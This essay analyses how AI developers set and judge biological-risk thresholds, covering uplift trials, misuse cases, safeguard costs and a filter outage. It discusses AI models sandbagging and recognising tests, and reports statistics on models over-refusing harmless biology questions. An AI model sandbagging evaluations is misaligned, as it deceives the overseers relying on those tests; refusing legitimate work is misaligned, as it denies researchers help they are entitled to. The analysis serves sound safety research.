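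Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Anthropic left a margin in case customers trained a model further or a thief modified a stolen copy. It planned a new full assessment after six months of improvements in elicitation, or when a model improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in "effective compute". This measure combines computing power with gains in efficiency. If a model was just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow an increase smaller than fourfold until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

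Nobody knows how to set these margins precisely. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its tests in one field were not designed to establish that buffer. Available methods could not confidently predict a buffer, so the company relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

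The remaining doubt is whether the model did its best. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test sandbagging. It is a particular problem for rule-out arguments because they depend on failures, and a model can deliberately fail at a task it is able to do. Showing an ability doesn't have this problem, since a model can't choose to succeed at a task beyond its ability.

If a model holds back on tests (sandbagging), OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit based on results from when the model was not holding back. Testers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as much lower scores on dangerous questions than on harmless ones of similar difficulty. That pattern doesn't prove sandbagging, because filtering dangerous material out of the training data would also produce it. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic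 lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### When a model passes the easy tests

When a model passes an easy proxy test, its developer loses a reason to be sure that the model is safe, without learning that it is dangerous. Similarly, someone who swims one length of a pool shows that they can swim, but not that they can cross the Channel.

A hypothetical example illustrates how this changes as models improve. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and all 10 pass a certain test. At first, only 20% of the harmless models, or 18, also pass. The 72 models that fail are all harmless, so the test clears most models in one step. Of the 28 that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 36%.

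A few years later, the harmless models have become better at science too, and 90% of them pass. Failing is still as reassuring as before, but the test now clears only 9 models out of 100. Of the 91 that pass, 10 are dangerous. That is about 11%, barely more than the 10% the developer would have assumed without testing, so a pass is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic described a similar position in February 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. Those tests alone were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

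The developer could respond with harder proxy tests. Passing a harder test is better evidence of danger because the test is closer to the real task. But a model is also less likely to need to pass it to do the real task, so failing it is less reassuring. For example, a novice might get dangerous help from a model that could not solve a laboratory problem only a leading specialist could solve. Developers therefore need easy tests to rule abilities out and hard tests to demonstrate them. If a model passes the easy tests but fails the hard ones, the developer can neither rule out the ability nor show that the model has it.

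### Three verdicts, two labels

The evidence can support three verdicts on whether a model has reached a threshold, but most public labels have room for only two.

| Verdict | In the invented trial | Does the risk tier apply? | Is the ability credited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Whole interval below 3 | No | No |
| Unresolved | Interval includes 3 | Yes | No |
| Demonstrated | Whole interval above 3 | Yes | Yes |

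The labels "ASL-3" and "High" apply both to models that have shown a dangerous ability and to models whose developers could not rule one out. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were both in the second group when they were released, but someone who saw only their tiers could easily have assumed that tests had shown them to be dangerous. OpenAI's internal process has a separate option for models that need more research, but its public rating does not.

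A low rating on a scale of general intelligence can reflect missing evidence, just as a high risk tier can. Morris and colleagues list Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", and that entry would be the same whether a system had clearly failed the tests or nobody had tested it properly. The models of late 2026 fit the second case better, because no one has published a broad enough set of results to place them on the scale.

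Google's two-stage system separates the verdicts better, but a model can be at the alert threshold whether or not Google DeepMind has ruled out the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was at the alert threshold for both cybersecurity and help with weapons, but Google DeepMind had ruled out the critical level only for cybersecurity.

The wording of an announcement is often more informative than the label. For example, readers could tell from OpenAI's wording when its verdict on Critical capability in cybersecurity changed from unresolved to demonstrated. Even the word "met" needs checking. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research, it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

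## Do models in a high tier actually help novices?

AI models help novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer, but it is much less clear that they help with laboratory work. The largest laboratory trial found no significant difference in how many novices completed a set of core tasks with and without AI, but too few people succeeded to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Written tests

SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025 to measure the practical knowledge that virologists gain from experience. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 172 of the 279 questions require images, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

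The questions are hard even for specialists. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Later models have scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview.

Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, was shocked that a model could do so well at a task that seemed to need years of lab work. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggests that people may call this knowledge "tacit" because they, unlike models, can't keep so many scattered details in mind without long experience.

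A high score doesn't show that a model would help a novice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that experts write the questions for such tests and use the correct technical terms. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask. OpenAI did not place o3 in its High tier, even though the model had beaten nearly all the experts.

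### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had access to AI models with novices who had only the internet, using eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four task sets those experts had taken.

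This is much better evidence of uplift than a model's own score. But each task ends with an answer on a screen, which a novice may be able to copy from the model without understanding it. In laboratory work, someone has to carry out the procedure by hand.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have, so people with more practice might gain more.

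### Planning trials

Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos Preview used longer tasks. In one, PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to work with. Other scientists had already published the method. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

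| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol. The best one from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, the same number as the best from the Opus 4.6 group.

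The groups were too small for close comparisons between models. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the Opus 4.5 group, although Opus 4.6 is the newer model. The conditions also differed slightly, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three.

A modest fall in the average number of failures can greatly increase the share of protocols that have none. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, about 1 protocol in 3,700 would have no failures when the average was 6.6, compared with about 1 in 140 when it was 4.3 and about 1 in 7 when it was 1.8. Real failures are probably linked, so these figures are only illustrative.

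The participants knew far more biology than the novice in the CB-1 definition, which limits what the trial can show about novices. But the model working alone with extra tools did about as well as the biologists did with its help, so a novice who handed it the whole task might get a protocol of similar quality. The novice would be less able than a biologist to find the mistakes, and Anthropic stresses that even an expert would find it difficult to carry out a perfect protocol.

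Anthropic's other trial covered catastrophic scenarios, which are closer to the concern behind CB-2. Ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan, and outside experts graded the results. A single plan would have been notable if the graders thought the model had substantially improved it, that someone could credibly carry it out, and that it stood out from what earlier models had produced.

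No plan was both greatly improved and likely to succeed. Even the best had technical gaps, and the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. All ten participants had access to the model, so the graders had to judge how much the model had contributed.

More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which means specific, actionable help that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. Several specialists found that the model helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people are bad at noticing errors outside their own field.

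Anthropic concluded that it was "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had passed the CB-1 threshold. It had much the same doubt about Claude Opus 4 eleven months earlier, when its most direct evidence was also a trial of written plans.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether models help people do the physical work. They ran their trial at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

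Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks, including measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. They had to work out how to do each task and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

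The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to the group in August.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

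The other results mostly favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

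Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

A 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would multiply to a nearly threefold gain overall. The trial showed no sign of this, with an estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks, though the interval is wide.

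Hong and colleagues concluded that the models gave novices little extra chance of finishing complex laboratory work, though they saw signs of a modest benefit. They acknowledge that the trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

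This is probably the "extensive wet-lab trial" whose results Anthropic described as ambiguous in February 2026. Anthropic did not name the trial, but it made the comment six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper, which thanks four Anthropic staff for help designing and running the study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, partly funded the study.

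### What held the novices back?

One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory work depends partly on muscle memory and the senses, and that people learn it from hands-on mentors. If so, text from a model would be a poor substitute for that training.

Some of the trial's results fit this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. During the study, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

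But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right components on a computer before assembling them by hand.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong components. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the wrong method.

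That left 29 people who could have succeeded in the lab, and 12 of them did. This success rate of 41% is about twice the 21% from the original count. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. Better advice would remove one obstacle, but only a trial with novices can show how many would then succeed by hand.

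SecureBio's scientists also question how much of an obstacle tacit skill is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They estimate, in a passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *October 2026 links*, that people can learn many of the relevant skills in days and become competent within a few weeks. They add that imperfect technique can still produce usable results, though they don't claim that basic skills alone would equip a person to make a weapon.

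The trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

If Jia and colleagues are right, the danger from novices is greater than sceptics believe, but less of it may be due to AI. A person who can learn a skill from videos in a few weeks doesn't need a model to teach it. A model would matter more for choosing a sound plan and correcting mistakes, but the models of 2025 often failed at these tasks.

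### Materials and organisation

Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and materials. They kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. A real attacker would need laboratory skill, but would also have to obtain the equipment and materials, combine the steps and avoid attracting attention.

People with the skills rarely attempt an attack. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with science. In 1995, a cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon it had made, but it could probably have killed many more if it had planned the release better.

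Models might help with organisation too. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well than the laboratory side, and most tests of AI models focus on designing and producing a pathogen. A laboratory trial could therefore miss uplift in planning.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* suggests how much these other obstacles might matter. Forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is only their judgement, but it shows why a laboratory ratio can't be read as the increase in overall risk.

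### Newer models and automated laboratories

The trial's models are now more than a year old, and its participants made limited use of them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of what had gone wrong in those participants' experiments. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which can overlay instructions on what a person sees, might convey practical skills better than text. They also warn that their results may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

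*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Users therefore need less skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Turner points out that the AutoDNA study does not show novices doing dangerous work or measure how much help they would get.

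The agents of late 2026 also have weaknesses that would matter to a novice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five of them records from real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. (It is separate from LAB-Bench, the older test that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.) GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the grading criteria.

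The agents interpreted earlier experiments well. They also often had the knowledge they needed, since a one-sentence hint could lead them to the right approach. An expert could supply that hint, but a novice probably couldn't. However, the tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, where researchers don't know the answer in advance. Someone following an established method would have fewer decisions to make.

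### The misuse cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of people using Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling".

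The people involved were working scientists, not novices. Their research could also have led to vaccines or medicines, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Some of the work had state support, and Anthropic was concerned that users had hidden where they were or what they were studying.

Anthropic's classifiers blocked some requests, but other users received help before the company banned their accounts. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, though the classifiers kept the researcher from using stronger models for this work. Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited and that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

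A newer model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application for another user in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus. They also allowed most of the work in two toxin cases, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons rather than specialists from studying new compounds.

These cases show that trained scientists want to use leading models for sensitive research and that some will break the rules to do so. We can't tell how much the models helped, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

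The cases are more relevant to uplift for experts than for novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more concerned about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that older models such as Claude Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 over a different risk, help for novices with known weapons, so this assessment does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

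### Were the 2025 models over the threshold?

The later evidence neither confirms nor refutes the 2025 activations. The developers had said only that they could not rule out a dangerous ability, and a trial published in February 2026 does not change what they knew the previous summer. The trial could have shown whether the models really had that ability, but its results are too imprecise to tell.

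Novices who spent eight weeks with Claude Opus 4 and its rivals, without classifiers, were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without the models. This is the best evidence that the models did not help. The combined analysis also makes uplift above about 2.6x unlikely for a typical task. That is just under the 2.8x that Anthropic considered acceptable in its planning trial for Claude Opus 4, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first is based on success in the laboratory and the second on marks for a written plan.

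Twofold uplift is still possible, and the policies don't specify whether that would count as "significantly" helping a novice. The attacker in Anthropic's definition also has up to a year, whereas the participants had 156 hours. With more time, the AI group's lead on the intermediate steps might have resulted in more completed tasks, or the internet group might have caught up.

The trial also can't settle the question for any one model, because participants could switch freely between models from three companies. Hong and colleagues don't mention ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in their description of those models, so the trial is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first decisions.

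A larger trial could give a clearer answer. It would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6%, based on the method Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial. That is more than four times as many people as took part in theirs, and the results would apply only to the models tested.

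## Is it reasonable to impose safeguards without proof of danger?

It can be reasonable to impose safeguards without proof of danger if the burden is small and the harm they might prevent is very large. Safeguards that block a lot of legitimate work are harder to justify without better evidence. AI developers have used both kinds.

### What activation changes

Most people who used Claude Opus 4 probably never noticed that it was under ASL-3. Its new filters covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic divided requests into those it prohibits, those that are clearly fine, and those that could be legitimate but might also help someone make a weapon. It then generated artificial examples of all three and trained the filters on them.

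Activation also brought measures that most users never see:

- Slower monitoring systems check conversations afterwards. They can't stop a conversation in progress, but they have time to be more accurate, so they can find harmful exchanges that the filters missed and harmless ones that the filters blocked.
- Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can get exemptions from some of the filters for sensitive but legitimate work. Anthropic continues to monitor their use.
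- Outsiders can earn rewards for reporting ways around the filters, which Anthropic aims to fix within days or weeks.
- An employee who needs access to a model's weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a slow connection gives staff more time to notice a theft.

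OpenAI took similar steps for ChatGPT agent. Teran describes in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* how the company sorts biological content into three colour-coded categories. It blocks red content, which is direct help with weapons. It usually allows only general answers about yellow content, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, and it normally allows green content, which is basic science. OpenAI can also suspend accounts and, in extreme cases, contact law enforcement.

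The safeguards make a large difference to how a model handles dangerous requests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 questions about hazardous biology to 52 models, all of which they think a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without ASL-3, refused 28.1%. Each question was a single message, so the test doesn't show how well the safeguards withstand someone who keeps trying.

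The filters have little effect on most other uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in Anthropic's real traffic. An earlier version had refused 0.38% and added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds about 1%.

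### The break-even probability

A simple calculation shows when safeguards are worth their cost. Let P be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and L the expected loss if a model over the threshold goes unprotected. Let r be the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them reduces the expected loss by P × L × r, so a developer should activate them when that is more than C. In other words, it should activate them when:

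P > C / (L × r)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With invented values of C = 10, L = 1,000 and r = 0.8, it is 10 / 800, or 1.25%, so the developer should activate the safeguards even if the model has only a 1 in 50 chance of being over the threshold. If C is 500 instead, the break-even probability is 62.5%, and the developer should wait until the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold.

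| Cost of safeguards (C) | Share of loss prevented (r) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.25% |
| 500 | 0.8 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.1 | None, because the cost exceeds any possible benefit |

The rule-out standard therefore suits cheap safeguards. In the invented trial with 20 people, the model had about a one in six chance of being over the threshold. That is far above 1.25%, so they would be worth having even though the trial had not shown any danger. After the trial with 150 people, the chance was only about 1 in 300, which is below 1.25%, so the developer could remove the safeguards.

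If safeguards cost 500, neither trial would justify them. A developer that followed the rule-out standard after the small trial would pay 500 to prevent an expected loss of about 133.

L is the hardest value to estimate. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic suggests that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. That implies the event itself would cause tens of trillions of dollars in damage. An unprotected model that raised the yearly chance of such an event by only 1 in 100,000 would add hundreds of millions of dollars to the expected damage each year.

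But nobody knows whether 1 in 100,000 is about right or off by a factor of ten. In the first row of the table, making L ten times larger lowers the break-even probability from 1.25% to 0.125%, and making it ten times smaller raises it to 12.5%. So two people who agree about a model's test results can still disagree about whether it needs safeguards.

The cost of the safeguards, C, is easier to measure, but part of it falls on people outside the company, such as scientists whose work the filters block. A developer that counted only its computing bill and lost sales would underestimate it.

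In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs" to the company, but warned that this might not be true of higher levels. As an example, it cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". A company therefore can't adopt that level of security as an inexpensive precaution.

### The case for precaution

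OpenAI was unsure how dangerous ChatGPT agent was, but Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*).

Part of Barak's argument is specific to biology. Materials are less of a barrier to making biological weapons than nuclear ones, so safety depends more on how few people have the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. Barak believed that ChatGPT agent without safeguards could help novices gain some of that knowledge. The 2025 laboratory trial did not settle how much this would help them in practice.

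Teran, who works with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also covers biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Teran considers this kind of precaution essential with new technologies. OpenAI had found that someone would probably have to ask questions repeatedly for weeks or months to make a weapon, which gives the company time to detect the attempt through monitoring.

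Mowshowitz is less sure that an attacker would need so long. Someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. In the earlier five-step example, help with the weakest step alone made success ten times as likely. If one answer is enough, filters that act immediately would matter more than monitoring that looks for a pattern.

Proof also takes a long time to get. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial before adding safeguards to each model would leave the model without them for much of its time in use.

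A developer can also correct the mistake of adding unnecessary safeguards more easily than the mistake of omitting necessary ones. It can switch off unneeded filters, but it can't undo a pandemic or recover every copy of stolen weights. This favours imposing safeguards early, provided that the developer keeps testing and removes those that prove unnecessary.

### Refused research

The main drawback of precaution is that filters block legitimate work. The low overall rate of 0.05% understates this problem because most people never ask about biology. If biology research made up 0.5% of all traffic and the filters blocked a tenth of it, the overall rate would still be only 0.05%.

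Marshall and colleagues also asked the 52 models 144 harmless biology questions. Most models answered more than 98%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Their wrong refusals were mostly on subjects close to the dangerous ones, where a question might mention a pathogen but ask only for general or widely known information. The test deliberately includes many such questions, so a biology student would probably get fewer refusals.

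Researchers who design proteins may meet more refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more worrying organism, or a toxin or a protein from a highly dangerous pathogen. Across 19 models, the refusal rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The model with the highest rate must have refused more than 80% of the harmless versions, even if it refused all the others. In automated research, a single refusal can stop the whole project.

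A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better at recognising danger. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the riskiest requests from the harmless ones, although six other models refused more requests overall. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) offers one explanation: refusals tend to depend more on a request's wording than on the biology behind it. A strict filter can therefore block routine work and still miss a real hazard.

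Anthropic accepted much more disruption to users when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, which caused a backlash, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In a small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the filters blocked all 15 questions from high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

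Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew its original filters would frustrate users, but developing more precise ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic updated the filters and reported that they diverted about 85% fewer biology questions. The updated filters still diverted professional work in fields such as virology and drug development.

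Fable 5 was closer than Claude Opus 4 to the expensive case in the table. But a higher probability of danger can justify a higher cost, and Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger for Fable 5, since its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift.

One of two ways developers can reduce that burden is to make the safeguards more precise. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the hazardous questions when Marshall and colleagues first tested it and 73.5% in July 2026, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. Safeguards can therefore block more hazardous questions without blocking more legitimate work.

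The other is to give trusted scientists more access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use models with looser biology filters, and vetted organisations can use *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's most capable model for life sciences. This helps people who pass the checks, but it makes Anthropic the judge of who counts as a legitimate researcher. Independent scientists may find it harder to qualify than those at large companies or universities.

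### Alarms that nobody confirms

Developers may lose credibility if they keep activating safeguards and never establish that a model was dangerous. Even a developer with perfect judgement would have this problem. If it activated safeguards for 20 models, each with a 5% chance of being over the threshold, about 19 would be below it. All 20 decisions could still be right if the safeguards imposed little burden.

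Whether attacks occur is a poor test of the decision to impose safeguards, because safeguards exist to prevent attacks. A year without an attack could mean that the safeguards worked, that the model was never dangerous, or that nobody tried. The misuse cases that WDBO and other outlets reported in September 2026 don't settle the question either, because they involved trained scientists rather than novices.

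Developers can protect their credibility by saying how sure they are that a model is dangerous and announcing what they later find. OpenAI later confirmed its suspicion of Critical capability in cybersecurity, while Google DeepMind, which had been unsure about biology, later said that none of its models had reached a critical level. If safeguards stay in place indefinitely and the developer never announces a further finding, outsiders can't judge whether the first decision was sensible.

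### Evidence for governments

When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to add safeguards and hoped to use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. In February 2026, it conceded that this effort to persuade others had mostly failed. Anthropic had often been unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

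This is a serious problem because one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm if attackers can get equally good help from a more permissive model. The most permissive model that Marshall and colleagues tested answered 95% of the hazardous questions. In the table, reducing r from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the break-even probability for cheap safeguards from 1.25% to 10%, and expensive safeguards are no longer worth having at all.

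The problem is smaller if the permissive models are also less capable, as many are. Marshall and colleagues measured whether a model answered, not whether its answer was correct or useful. A strict policy on the most capable models can still prevent harm while the others are less capable, but its value falls as they catch up.

Governments can reasonably ask for better evidence before danger is proven. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that they require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results. These duties would give governments better evidence than a company's own word. They would also be less burdensome than a ban or a compulsory filter, so weaker evidence can justify them.

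Outside evaluation matters most where a company's evidence is hard to check. *Review of the CB risk determination* critiques Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1 and finds that this judgement depends largely on subjective evidence. The review recommends that third parties verify the main claims or make their own assessment.

Anthropic's policy influenced others even without proof that any model was dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version, and California, New York and the European Union have started requiring developers to publish such frameworks. But publishing a framework is a modest demand, and it doesn't guarantee that a company's safeguards work.

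### Eleven months without filters

Assigning a model to a risk tier reduces risk only where the tier's safeguards are running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not been running on part of its own traffic since it first activated ASL-3.

The gap affected the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help Anthropic train its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, no blocking filters ran there from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had hired and vetted them, and many of these companies screened too loosely to stop even the kind of attacker that CB-1 describes.

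The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and kept the traffic out of the records Anthropic reviews, so monitoring could not catch what the filters missed. Separate layers of protection are much less useful if one mistake can disable them together. For example, if a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of dangerous conversations independently, only 1% get past both, but all of them get through if the same setting turns both off.

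Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

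Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This conclusion is reassuring, but it depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged any dangerous conversations, since staff did not read the millions it did not flag.

The gap also makes r in the break-even calculation hard to estimate. Suppose filters stop 80% of the harm wherever they run, but a tenth of the risk comes from places they don't cover. Then r is 0.72, not 0.8. It could be much lower if attackers look for unprotected places, because a small share of the traffic might then account for most of the risk.

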